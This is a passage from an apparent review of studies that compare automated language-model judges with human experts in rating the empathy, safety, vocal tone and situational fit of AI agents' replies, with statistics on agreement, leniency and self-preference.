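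The judges ranked the nine models in roughly the same order as the clinicians did, but their actual scores matched less closely. On empathy, the intraclass correlation was 0.84 to 0.91 for consistency but only 0.29 to 0.50 for absolute agreement. The agreement on ranking is uncertain because each correlation compares just nine averages. For GPT-4o, the 95% interval for consistency runs from 0.33 to 0.89.

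Consistency was lower for relevance and safety, falling as low as 0.31 for relevance and 0.26 for safety. Badawi and colleagues suggest that judging these qualities may need expertise that the models lack.

### The two studies on one scale

Kumar and colleagues measure agreement on single conversations, whereas Badawi and colleagues first average each model's scores over 1,000 conversations. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges' scores for single pieces of behaviour correlated with human scores at 0.14 to 0.60, and averaging over each model's behaviour raised the agreement substantially.

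Badawi and colleagues publish error figures detailed enough to calculate weighted kappa for single replies. For GPT-4o on empathy, the average squared difference between judge and clinician is 1.39. Pairing their scores at random would give 1.98, the sum of the two variances (0.95 and 0.36) and the squared leniency (0.67). Kappa is therefore 1 − 1.39/1.98, or 0.30.

The same calculation for the other judges and qualities gives the last column below. Each cell shows the range across the four judges.

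| Quality | Consistency of model averages | Absolute agreement of model averages | Leniency in points | Weighted kappa on single replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.48 to 0.84 | 0.25 to 0.77 | 0.43 to 0.58 |
| Informativeness | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.68 to 0.92 | −0.14 to 0.46 | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.29 to 0.50 | 0.58 to 0.82 | 0.30 to 0.39 |
| Relevance | 0.31 to 0.73 | 0.14 to 0.74 | 0.05 to 0.43 | 0.28 to 0.35 |
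| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.60 | 0.12 to 0.25 | 0.24 to 0.44 |

Agreement about empathy on single replies was 0.30 to 0.39. Kumar and colleagues' judge scored 0.35 on the question labeled "Empathy" in their source. The two studies hardly conflict on that kind of question, and neither result would justify relying on the judge alone to identify cold replies.

The table also shows that, on single replies, the judges matched clinicians about as well on relevance and safety as on empathy. Consistency was low on these two qualities because the nine models had similar averages (4.46 to 4.96 for safety, for example), which made them hard to rank. So the study gives no strong reason to think that judges are worse at safety than at empathy. But a kappa of 0.24 to 0.44 is poor for safety, where missing a single unsafe reply can do harm.

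Automated judges do best on guidance and informativeness by every measure except leniency, where the results are mixed. This fits Kumar and colleagues' finding that judges do well on practical advice.

Leniency accounts for part of the low kappa on empathy. Subtracting each judge's average leniency from its scores raises kappa to between 0.44 and 0.48. The remaining disagreement is about which replies show more empathy, and subtracting a constant cannot remove it.

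Some of that disagreement may come from the clinicians. Badawi and colleagues put the reading time at 5 to 10 minutes per conversation and 80 to 170 hours in total, which is enough to read each conversation once. Each human score therefore probably reflects a single clinician's opinion, and they don't report how well the clinicians agreed with each other. If any two clinicians' scores correlated at 0.58, roughly the level of Kumar and colleagues' experts, even a judge that always gave the average clinician's score would correlate at only 0.76 (the square root of 0.58) with one clinician's scores. The actual correlations on single replies were between 0.47 and 0.50, so noise in the human scores explains part of the shortfall but probably not all of it.

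The two studies also used different kinds of responses. Kumar and colleagues' judge evaluated responses by ordinary people, some of whom changed the subject or gave unwanted advice. Badawi and colleagues' judges mostly evaluated replies from models instructed to be supportive and emotionally attuned. It is easier to tell a kind response from a thoughtless one than to tell two kind responses apart.

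### Narrow questions and broad ones

The rubrics also differ. Badawi and colleagues ask for one empathy score and define each level in a line, such as "deeply empathic, fully acknowledges and validates" for a 5. Most of Kumar and colleagues' questions are more specific. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) similarly suggests that overly broad criteria and an overly fine ten-point scale may explain why an earlier mental-health study found very little agreement between judges and people.

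However, breadth can't be the whole explanation. Kumar and colleagues also asked a broad question, whether a response would make the other person feel cared for, and the judge reached 0.60 on it.

The best results for a detailed rubric, one with 47 parts, come from *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), which tests how chatbots handle conversations about suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and drug or alcohol misuse. At least three clinicians rated each of 151 transcripts, and the researchers combined their ratings into a consensus. A GPT-4o judge matched that consensus on 94.2% of 6,751 items, whereas pairs of clinicians matched each other on 89.4%. The judge matched the consensus on 100% of items about supportive conversation.

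That perfect score is weak evidence of the judge's accuracy, because the chatbots did almost uniformly well on supportive conversation and a judge that passed everything would have come close to it. Agreement about how well a chatbot explored the user's risk is more informative, because chatbots' average scores on it ranged from 22 to 93 out of 100. There the judge matched the consensus on 87.0% of items, while pairs of clinicians matched each other on 82.1%. Vowels and colleagues used the 151 transcripts for both calibration and validation, so agreement on new conversations could be lower. Still, the judge, GPT-4o, did much better here, with specific items to check, than in Badawi and colleagues' study, where it was the most lenient judge of empathy.

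### Choosing the better conversation

A randomised experiment on empathy training provides evidence for operators who only want to know which of two versions of an agent shows more empathy. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 people comforted a chatbot that played somebody in trouble, such as a person who had lost a job or a parent. Each participant had three such conversations. Some received advice from an AI coach in between, some watched short videos, some had both and some had neither.

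GPT-4o then judged the conversations in two ways. It answered the six Lend an Ear questions on a five-point scale, and the researchers added the scores for the three desirable behaviours and subtracted those for the three undesirable ones, giving a total between −12 and 12. It also picked the better of two conversations in 50,000 comparisons. The researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, which rank chess players by their wins and losses.

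As a check on the judge, 150 lay raters each compared ten pairs of conversations and chose the one in each pair that would make someone sharing a trouble feel more heard. The ranking from these choices correlated at 0.85 with the Elo ranking and at 0.75 with the ranking by total score.

These figures are high partly because of the study's design. The 150 conversations came in equal numbers from each tenth of the Elo ranking, so the best and worst were well represented. Each conversation also appeared in about 20 comparisons, so the human ranking averages over many choices.

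Agreement is weaker on single choices. When two conversations differed by one point on the judge's scale, people picked the higher-scoring one 51% of the time, which is about chance. They did so 73% of the time when the difference was five points and 93% when it was ten. A curve fitted to all the choices is flatter, with 65% at five points and 79% at ten. Scores in the first conversations had a standard deviation of 4.1 points, so two conversations picked at random would typically differ by four or five points. The judge and a lay rater would agree on such a pair roughly two times in three.

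The raters also had no training in empathic communication, and lay raters often disagree with experts about it. The experiment therefore supports using a judge to predict which set of conversations lay people will prefer, given enough conversations, but it doesn't show whether experts would prefer the same set. The judge was again reading human-written messages, so the result also doesn't show how well it would rank two polished AI agents.

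### Overrated answers and newer judges

Professionals who rate AI-written answers often find faults that automated judges miss. *CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) took 100 questions from a public counselling forum, each with its most popular answer by a therapist, and added answers from GPT-4, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. One hundred mental health professionals rated the answers without knowing their source, with five rating each answer. Nine language models rated the same answers with the same rubric. These judges systematically overrated AI-written answers and overlooked safety concerns that the professionals identified.

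Erratic human ratings are unlikely to explain this, since Krippendorff's alpha among the professionals was 0.83 for empathy, calculated within each question and then averaged.

The professionals' ratings suggest that an automated judge would tend to miss unsafe advice if it let a warm manner influence its other scores. Llama's answers had the highest average for empathy, 4.22 out of 5, but the professionals flagged 14% of them for medical advice that only a licensed professional should give, compared with 7% for GPT-4 and 8% for Gemini. Warmth and unsafe advice don't always go together, though. The therapists' answers had the lowest average for empathy, 2.72, and the highest rate of such advice, 17%.

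Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, tested two newer judges, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, alongside Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three scored 3,000 AI messages from conversations about mental health, companionship and coaching from 0 to 5. A psychologist scored a sample of the messages, and the comparison with the judges used 173 of them.

| Judge | Leniency on empathy in points | Absolute agreement on empathy |
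| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.25 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Two of the judges barely agreed with the psychologist on individual messages. In the largest disagreements, the judges gave a 4 or 5 to messages that the psychologist considered warm but hollow and scored 1 or 2. The rubric in their prompt capped performative validation at 3, so a warning evidently isn't enough to prevent these high scores. But Claude was stricter than the psychologist, so leniency is common among judges but not universal.

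These results need some caution because the psychologist works for the Keemans' company and helped design the rubric, and the paper introduces the company's own judge. The psychologist was also the only human rater, so an agreement of 0.02 could partly reflect that person's standards being unusual.

Researchers have tested newer judges on medical answers, but for safety and usefulness rather than empathy. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four judges with human raters on 50 answers. GPT-5.5 was too lenient on 16 answers and too strict on one, and Opus, Gemini and Grok were also too lenient more often than too strict. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), judges and specialists ranked the same AI tools. Agreement with the specialists' rankings, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for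 Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers.

The judges in the empathy studies are older than the best models available in late 2026. Their exact error rates may not apply to newer judges, but these may still have the same problem. In Han and Kim's comparison, for instance, Claude Opus 5.5 matched users' votes less well than the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

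### Why judges are lenient

Researchers have proposed several causes of leniency, but few have tested them on empathy.

One possible explanation for judges' leniency is that they favour their own writing. Earlier research found that models recognise and favour text they produced. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports that later research linked this preference to how familiar the text is to the judge, whichever model wrote it. Badawi and colleagues excluded the scores that judges gave to their own replies and still found leniency of 0.58 to 0.82 points on empathy, so favouritism towards their own replies can't explain that leniency. A general preference for AI-written prose still could, since language models wrote most of the replies.

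Keeman and Keeman measured self-preference directly by having each judge score replies from all three companies' models. Gemini scored its own replies 0.99 points above the average of the other two judges, on an overall score in which empathy counts for a fifth. But it also scored higher than the other judges across all 3,000 messages, by an average of 0.70 points, which implies a gap of about 0.56 on replies it had not written. The gap was therefore roughly 0.4 points larger on its own replies.

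The same arithmetic changes the result for Claude, which Keeman and Keeman describe as mildly self-critical because it scored its own replies 0.12 points lower than the other judges did. But it scored the remaining replies about 0.9 points lower than they did, so it was much more lenient with its own. Both differences might arise without self-preference, since judges have more room to disagree about weak replies than about replies they all score near the top. The experiment can't separate a preference for one's own style from real differences in quality, and its results don't include a self-preference figure for empathy alone.

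A second proposed cause is length. Judges reward longer answers in general tasks, but none of these empathy studies lengthened a reply without changing its content. In the coaching experiment, advice from the AI coach raised participants' empathy scores by about one standard deviation, while the average conversation grew only from 202 to 207 words for personal troubles and from 195 to 203 for troubles at work, so length can't explain that improvement. It might still inflate the scores of AI agents, whose replies can be far longer than a person's.

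Stock phrases of sympathy are a more plausible explanation. In the conversation that Badawi and colleagues print, five of the ten replies open with "It sounds like". In the coaching experiment, Kumar and colleagues measured each message's novelty by comparing it with the most similar message from another participant. Novelty averaged about 0.44 in randomly chosen conversations and 0.35 to 0.38 in the highest-rated tenth. Four AI models in the supporter's role earned high scores with even less novel messages, at 0.18 to 0.20.

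Conventional wording is evidently correlated with high scores, but that doesn't show that it causes scoring errors. A phrase may have become conventional because it comforts people. Researchers could test this by showing experts and a judge the same reply with and without a stock sentence. For example, they could add "I can't imagine how hard this must be" to the bank's reply that asks the bereaved customer to sign for her card while she is away. If the sentence raised the judge's score more than the experts', it would be a cause of the judge's leniency.

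Keeman and Keeman blame how companies train models. People reward warm, agreeable answers during training, so a model learns to produce them and, on this account, wrongly scores them as empathetic when it acts as a judge. This would explain why judges from different companies make the same mistake, but it fits less well with Claude's strictness, since Claude also learned from human preferences.

The last and simplest possible explanation is that a judge's prompt doesn't make clear what the experts mean by a 3. Kumar and colleagues' prompt included three examples with expert scores, while Badawi and colleagues' prompt had only a one-line description of each score. Neither study tried both prompts on the same replies, so the effect of the examples is unknown.

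The coaching experiment does show that GPT-4o can give high marks sparingly. After their conversations, 87% of participants said that they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but GPT-4o's ratings agreed in only 9% of cases. Participants' self-ratings can't replace expert ratings, but the 9% figure shows that GPT-4o did not approve every sympathetic message. A model's leniency seems to depend on the text and the criteria, so operators need to measure it on their own agent's replies, with their own rubric.

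## Can automated judges hear tone of voice?

The judges in the empathy studies all read text, and a transcript loses a voice's pitch and pace and the length of its pauses. On the telephone, the bank's agent could say "I am very sorry about your father" slowly and quietly or quickly and brightly, and the transcript would be identical. Without timestamps, a transcript also doesn't show when the agent interrupted the customer.

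Automated judges can answer some questions from the words alone. *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026) had pairs of voice models talk to each other and asked what each side had decided. Five experts listened to the recordings, and Claude Opus 5, reading only text, matched their majority answer 89.3% of the time. The experts matched one another 77% to 88% of the time.

In *HumDial-EIBench*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) played acted emotional conversations to eight voice models and collected their spoken replies. Language models scored the words for empathy, while ten people scored the voice for warmth and fitting changes of tone, because Wang and colleagues consider automated tools unreliable for judging voice. In Chinese, GPT-4o-audio scored highest of the eight for its words and lowest for its voice, so an operator who relied on a text judge would have chosen the agent whose voice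 listeners rated lowest.

### How an audio judge takes in a recording

Several of the studies below use Gemini as an audio judge. According to Google's developer guide *Audio understanding*, Gemini turns each second of sound into 32 tokens, the units a language model processes. A five-minute call becomes 9,600 tokens, roughly ten times as many as its words would need, which leaves plenty of room for pitch and pace.

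The guide also says that Gemini reduces audio quality and merges stereo channels into one. This could matter for the Salesforce study described below, whose prompts tell Gemini that the agent is on the left channel and the caller on the right. Salesforce used Gemini through another Google service, Vertex AI. If that service also merges the channels, the judge had to tell the speakers apart by their voices.

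### The Salesforce study

In July 2026, Sayyad and colleagues at Salesforce published a test of the audio judges that the company uses on its customer-support voice agent. They used 209 recorded sessions, made up of 152 conversations and 57 deliberately damaged clips. The simulated callers had a range of accents, and some were assigned a behaviour such as whispering or talking over the agent.

Three people contracted by Salesforce practised on five sessions and discussed their disagreements. They then scored every session from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the same recordings with the prompts Salesforce already used in production.

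| Quality | Judge within a point of the human average | All three people within a point of each other | Rank correlation, judge with people | Rank correlation, people with each other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handling of accents | 92.3% | 88.5% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Clarity of speech | 90.9% | 50.7% | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Clarity of audio | 89.0% | 67.0% | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Naturalness of speech rhythm | 67.5% | 52.2% | 0.08 | 0.11 |
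| Pronunciation of names and numbers | 66.5% | 76.6% | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Sound quality during interruptions | 60.3% | 17.7% | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Matching the caller's pace | 48.8% | 54.5% | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Overall fidelity | 43.5% | 62.2% | −0.01 | 0.11 |

For six of the eight qualities, the judge's score was within a point of the human average on 60% to 92% of sessions. But the judge ranked the sessions very differently from the three human raters, who also ranked them very differently from each other. Krippendorff's alpha among the raters was between −0.15 and 0.08 on every quality, including −0.05 for naturalness of rhythm and 0.08 for matching the caller's pace.

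Sayyad and colleagues attribute the low alphas to the ceiling effect and write that the raters agreed on the vast majority of sessions. The third column of the table doesn't support this. On clarity of speech, the highest and lowest human scores were more than a point apart in about half the sessions. Scores for interruptions averaged 3.20, well below the top of the scale, but alpha was only 0.05. One rater averaged 2.24 on interruptions and another averaged 3.92.

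A judge can come close to the average of people who disagree without hearing much at all. The study's counts of sessions with a human average of 4 or more make it possible to work out how a judge that always gave a 5 would have done. It would have been within a point on 97% of sessions for accents, 91% for pronunciation, 84% for overall fidelity and 67% for pace, beating Gemini on all four. (On fidelity Gemini had a handicap, because its prompt allowed only three scores, which the researchers converted to 1, 3 and 5.)

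The damaged clips also account for the one fairly strong correlation among the human raters, which was for clarity of audio. Without them, on the remaining 152 conversations, that rank correlation drops from 0.47 to 0.07, so the raters agreed about which recordings sounded broken but hardly at all about which of the others sounded clearer. On these 152 conversations, the automated judge came within a point of the human average 69.7% of the time for naturalness and 59.9% for pace, with rank correlations of 0.06 and 0.10.

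### The damaged recordings

Sayyad and colleagues made the clips by damaging ten good recordings in six ways. They cut off the peaks of the sound wave (clipping), added noise, inserted a short silence, removed a fragment, swapped a vowel, or halved the sampling rate and restored it. Their analysis covers the eight recordings with complete human scores. They counted damage as detected if the score fell by at least one point from the undamaged version, using the average of the three people's scores for the human result.

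When clipping damaged the audio, the people marked down clarity of audio on all 8 recordings and the judge on none. The judge instead marked down naturalness of rhythm on 4 of the 8 and overall fidelity on 4, where the people marked down neither. Sayyad and colleagues conclude that the judge detected the distortion but attributed it to the way the agent spoke. An operator relying on those scores might adjust the agent's voice when the fault was in the line. When the damage was noise, the people marked down pronunciation on all 8 recordings and the judge on none.

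According to the paper's summary, the judge was at least as sensitive as the people in 45 of 48 combinations of damage and quality. But in 41 of them the test found no significant difference, which means little with eight or fewer recordings. Only the two complete misses remain significant under a stricter test that accounts for the fact that the judge and the people scored the same clips.

Some of the judge's apparent sensitivity may also be due to chance. A single score can easily change by a point between runs, while the average of three people's scores is steadier. Scoring the undamaged recordings twice would have measured this variation, but the study reports no such check. None of the six kinds of damage changed the agent's manner, for example by making it sound bored or impatient.

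### A different model and the cost of people

The team then scored all the sessions again with two newer models. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked the sessions about as closely to the human ranking as the first model had, but its scores were much lower. Its average score for audio clarity was 2.81, compared with 4.33 from people, and its average for matching the caller's pace was 2.59, compared with 4.03. Its scores were within a point of the human average in only 34.9% of sessions for clarity and 37.3% for pace. An operator who sends every call scored below 3 to a reviewer would have far more calls to review after switching to this judge, even though the agent hadn't changed. A new judge model therefore needs its scores rechecked as well as its ranking.

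Gemini 3.5 Flash did better, scoring within a point of the human raters on at least 69% of sessions for every quality and on 92.3% for naturalness. But its rank correlation with the human raters on naturalness was only 0.13. Most of the improvement therefore came from matching the general level of the human scores, not from distinguishing natural voices from robotic ones.

Sayyad and colleagues estimate that human rating costs about 100 times as much as the judge. A person needs 6 to 8 minutes to score a five-minute session, so three people scoring 100 sessions a week need about 35 hours between them, while the judge costs a few dollars. They call this a "directional internal estimate". The saving is probably real even if the true ratio is several times smaller, but it is useful only for qualities on which the judge's scores are informative.

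### Does this make the judge a fourth rater?

Sayyad and colleagues conclude that the judge can replace one of the three human raters, or serve as a fourth, on the qualities where the evidence supports it. They point out that on five of the eight qualities, the judge's rank correlation with the human raters was within 0.07 of the raters' correlation with each other. They acknowledge choosing the 0.07 cut-off after seeing the data.

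The bigger problem is that the human raters agreed so little with one another. Alpha among the three was below 0.1 on all eight qualities, and at that level even random answers can pass Omar and colleagues' replacement test. The judge resembles a fourth rater mainly in that a fourth rater might not have agreed with the other three either. For pace and overall fidelity, the team itself blames the rubric and suggests rewriting it before anyone relies on the scores.

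The qualities are also mostly about sound. The rubric for interruptions, for instance, covers pops and clicks but not whether interrupting was rude. Naturalness of rhythm comes closest to tone because its top score requires emotional expressiveness, but a voice that earns that score can still be unkind. The team built the judges it tested, which gives it a reason to read mixed results favourably, though it also published the ratings and the judge's worst misses. The study supports using such a judge as an inexpensive check for some technical faults, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the judge can assess warmth.

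### The same words in a different voice

The cleanest way to test whether a judge detects tone is to change the voice while keeping the words the same. In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) recorded synthetic voices saying the same sentence with two emotions and wrote a suitable reply to each. The judge received one version and chose between the two replies, so guessing would be right half the time.

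Four Gemini models chose correctly 59% to 65% of the time when the prompt included an instruction to attend to emotion and voice, and 52% to 55% of the time without it. The median person scored 63% with the same instruction, so single sentences were hard for people too. Gemini 3 Pro reached 91% when it was given both recordings and both replies to match up. It can evidently detect the difference between two voices, but an operator's judge usually receives only one recording.

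People did much better than the models on whole conversations. In these, the assistant failed the user at one of two points, the user then began to sound frustrated, and the right reply depended on what had caused the frustration. The median person scored 90%, while the Gemini models scored 52% to 55%, close to guessing. Gemini 3 Pro did slightly worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Miller and colleagues used synthetic speech for most of this work, but they also checked the single-sentence test with human voices and found a very similar pattern of errors.

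*Hearing Between the Lines* (Chandra, Miller and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by most of the same team, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, the main model in the Salesforce study, on pairs of spoken replies. Trained raters judged whether the first reply in each pair had the better vocal delivery, the second did, both were good or both were bad. Gemini agreed with them 21.4% of the time on one dataset and 37.7% on another, compared with 25% for random guessing. Given only transcripts, it scored 29.8% and 35.4%, so access to the recordings hardly helped. People agreed with each other 82% and 75% of the time, far more than the Salesforce raters' low correlations would suggest, perhaps because they were comparing two replies directly and many of the tasks called for an obvious vocal style.

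These models do poorly partly because they rely on the words. In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025), actors spoke neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" with different emotions. Gemini 2.5 Flash named the emotion correctly 25.6% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 34.9%, compared with 16.9% for always giving the most common answer. In Wang and colleagues' recordings, Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the right emotion from four options 62% of the time in English and 50% in Chinese when the voice contradicted the words. When the voice matched the words, the figures were 70% and 80%.

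### Sarcasm and warmth

Sarcasm is the obvious case in which voice and words conflict, but giving a model the recording can introduce errors. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hear What They Expect*, tested models on clips from English sitcoms and Chinese stand-up comedy. Adding the recording to the transcript raised Gemini 3 Flash's false-alarm rate by 13 percentage points in English and 5 in Chinese.

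To find the cause, the researchers took sincere clips that two Qwen models had classified correctly, raised the pitch by 8.8% and lengthened the pauses. The Qwen models then labelled 19% to 61% of them sarcastic, depending on the model, the language and how the audio was processed. Gemini made the same mistake on 5% to 17%. Yet genuine sarcasm in the English clips tended to have a lower pitch. A judge with this bias could mistake a grieving caller, whose voice rises and breaks off, for a sarcastic one.

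Specialised software also does worse on spontaneous speech than on television dialogue. *ProSarc* (2026), a sarcasm detector that uses only audio, had an F1 score of 75.3 out of 100 on sitcom clips and 62.9 on spontaneous speech. F1 penalises both missed sarcasm and false alarms. Half the sitcom clips are sarcastic, so labelling them all sarcastic would score about 67.

Direct evidence on whether automated judges can detect warmth is scarce. In *EchoMind* (2025), people rated the vocal empathy of GPT-4o-Audio notably lower than an automated judge did. They mainly objected to its formal timbre and found other models' voices softer and warmer. Operators would want an audio judge to catch this kind of difference.

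*Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles* (Chiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable results. Voice models had to say a sentence in a prescribed way, for example while sobbing or with stress on a certain word. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores correlated with human raters' scores at 0.64, slightly above the 0.60 correlation between human raters. However, the judge was told exactly what to check for, and some failures could be detected from the words alone, as when a model read out "sigh" instead of sighing.

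In another task, the models had to find a suitable style for a role-played conversation, which is much closer to what a bank's agent has to do. Here the correlation between Gemini's scores and people's fell to 0.32, and the correlation between different people's scores fell to 0.25. Gemini also scored the four voice models 0.7 to 1.0 points higher than people did.

### Comparing agents and measuring the voice

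As with text, an audio judge may rank agents well even when its verdicts on single recordings are mediocre. An audio judge in *SpeechParaling-Bench* (2026) produced rankings of voice models that correlated with people's at 0.90 in Chinese and 1.00 in English. The judge in *DRAMA-Eval* (2026) scored 65% to 73% for agreement with individual people on single comparisons between generated and real dialogue. This score gives half credit when only the judge or the person calls a tie, so a judge that always answered "tie" would score at least 50%.

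For single calls, a more promising approach is to measure the voice separately. *ParaS2S* (2025) found that general audio models tend to report vocal qualities that fit the words but aren't in the recording, so its judge extracts the transcript and the speaking style in separate steps. Chandra and colleagues used simple software to measure pitch, energy and signs of emotion, then gave the results to a text judge in written form. Its agreement with people on vocal delivery rose to 39.6% and 48.1% on the two datasets. This was higher than when the same model judged the recordings, but still far below the 82% and 75% agreement between people.

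## Can automated judges tell whether a reply fits its situation?

A reply's warmth usually shows in its words or the voice that speaks them, but its fit depends on things outside the reply: what the two sides said earlier, what the customer has already been through, what manners they expect, and what they meant but didn't write. The studies of written empathy suggest that automated judges have trouble assessing fit. Kumar and colleagues' judge did worse than lay raters at rating whether a response seemed appropriate, and Badawi and colleagues' judges were unreliable on the relevance and safety of mental-health replies.

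Suppose two customers write to a bank, "My card still hasn't come", and its AI agent answers both with "I'm so sorry. I know how stressful this is, and I'll chase it up today." The first customer has never complained before, and the apology suits her. The second received the same apology and promise on Monday and Wednesday, but nothing happened, so he will probably find the third apology insulting. A judge that reads only the last message and the reply gets identical input in both cases, so it has no basis for scoring the replies differently.

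The judge might fail here because it never received the messages from Monday and Wednesday, which the operator can supply. Or it might receive them and still give the third apology a high score because the wording is kind, in which case more context won't help. To find out which, the operator can have the judge score the same replies with and without the history, then compare both sets of scores with those of people who have read it. If the history brings the judge's scores closer to the human ones, the judge was missing information.

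### What the judge doesn't know

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) made the first half of this comparison, without the human scores. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered general questions about health and personal finance. People with professional experience in those fields wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems, such as a low income, a chronic illness and little social support. OpenAI's o3 then scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for the client in a profile.

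For highly vulnerable clients, the same answers' scores fell from about 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For clients of medium vulnerability, the scores fell by about a point on health and hardly changed on finance. For the least vulnerable, the generic score was about right or slightly too strict.

The profile clearly changes the judge's verdict, but the experiment can't show that the new verdict is correct. A judge that reads about someone's debts and illnesses might mark down any advice. Kempermann and colleagues are somewhat reassured by finding the same pattern across three models and two subjects, but the same judge scored all six combinations, so any bias it had would produce the same pattern.

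Their second experiment tested whether users might supply the context themselves. The researchers added one, three or five facts about the client to each question. They chose either the facts users said they would be most likely to mention or the facts professionals considered most relevant. Neither set of facts fully closed the gap between the two kinds of score, so an operator can't assume that a conversation contains everything the judge needs. At the bank, the history of broken promises would have to come from the customer's file.

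A low score from an informed judge may also be unfair to the agent, which had not seen the profiles either. The score means that the reply was wrong for this person, not necessarily that the agent should have known better. The remedy is to give the agent more information, unless it should have known better from what it had, in which case its instructions need to change.

Sometimes the text leaves out information that only a person involved knows. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) used a judge to sort remarks by politeness strategy, from blunt statements to hints. On 43 remarks that the researchers had labelled the same way, the judge matched their label 91% of the time. On 135 comments about another person's performance, such as a recital, it matched the human labels only 70% of the time. It recognised all 31 blunt comments but just one of the 14 indirect criticisms.

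The people who labelled those comments knew what each speaker privately thought. If a speaker rated a recital 0 out of 3 and said "It was interesting", the labellers counted the remark as a veiled criticism. The judge had only the remark, which could have been sincere, and a human reader with only the remark would have had the same difficulty. Operators face the same ambiguity whenever a customer ends a conversation with "OK, thanks", which can mean the problem is solved or the customer has given up.

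### Literal readings and inferred ones

Judging whether a reply fits its situation often requires inferring what someone meant. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an automated judge can recognise a good inference. Five models each interpreted 712 excerpts from interviews with eight mathematics teachers, writing one sentence per excerpt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored all 3,560 sentences using ready-made metrics from Amazon's Bedrock service. Trained raters scored 60 of them, with three people rating each.

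In the largest disagreements, the judge favored interpretations that matched the speaker's words literally, while people favored ones that inferred what the speaker meant. After an interviewer said, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", one model wrote that the interviewer was astonished. People gave this interpretation 4.89 out of 5, but the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because it introduced information "not explicitly stated". Another excerpt began "So we're talking about a PD that", and a model wrote that the interviewee was discussing professional development. The judge gave this 5 for correctness, but people gave it 2.44 because the speaker was only acknowledging a change of subject.

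Much of the disagreement between the judge and the human raters comes from the choice of metric. Amazon defines faithfulness as staying within the context provided, without unsupported information. Under the human rubric, the highest marks went to capturing implied intentions and meaning beyond the literal text. A judge that follows Amazon's definition will therefore mark down some sentences that score well under the human rubric.

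At least one score looks wrong even by Amazon's definition. A model interpreted "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay" as the speaker describing extensive experience as an educator. The judge gave this interpretation full marks for faithfulness, while people gave it 2.22.

The choice of metric matters because operators may use a ready-made one for convenience. If the bank's agent told the customer who had already received three apologies, "It sounds as though you've stopped believing us", a faithfulness metric could penalise the reply for inferring the customer's distrust, even though that inference is what makes the reply fit.

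*What Makes a Good Response?* (Ivey, Field and Xiao, 2026) compared GPT-5.4 with human raters who used the same rubrics and saw the same material, which was an excerpt from a research interview, the excerpt before it and a sentence or two about the project. Five graduate students experienced in analysing interviews rated 100 excerpts on eight measures, with three students rating each excerpt. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) averaged 0.74 between GPT-5.4 and the median human rating, and 0.70 among the students. On the measure closest to fit, whether an answer addressed the interviewer's question, the figures were 0.76 and 0.60.

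These figures somewhat overstate the judge's performance because the median rating is steadier than any one rater's, and the researchers balanced the sample so that high and low ratings were equally common. The judge also rated what people said in interviews rather than an agent's replies. Still, given the same questions and context, it did about as well as a person.

Ivey and colleagues then examined 40 disagreements, the five largest on each of the eight measures. In 10, the participant had given a very short answer, such as "mm-hmm" or "No. Not really.", and the judge rated it lower than people did on most measures. In 19, the participant had used a particular group's language without explaining it, as when Marines mentioned "EPWs" (enemy prisoners of war).

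The study doesn't report how common short answers and jargon were among the other excerpts, so these counts don't show how much either raises the risk of error. The two probably need different remedies. A glossary might help a judge with jargon, because the meaning is missing from the transcript. A short answer is already complete, so marking it down for brevity is an error of judgement. The same bias could lower the score of an agent that tells a hurried customer, "Done, it's cancelled."

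### Flawless answers that people liked less

In *EmplifAI* (She, Pereira and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote short exchanges in Japanese between a patient with a chronic illness and a supporter. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 100 exchanges from each model on seven qualities, and three crowd workers rated each exchange on the same qualities. The table shows the average scores, out of 5, for OpenAI's o3-pro and a smaller DeepSeek model.

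| Quality | o3-pro, judge | o3-pro, people | DeepSeek, judge | DeepSeek, people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fluency | 4.97 | 4.57 | 4.11 | 4.48 |
| Consistency with the context | 4.98 | 4.46 | 4.16 | 4.21 |
| Understanding of the situation | 4.97 | 4.24 | 4.17 | 3.97 |
| Harmlessness | 5.00 | 4.21 | 4.32 | 4.30 |
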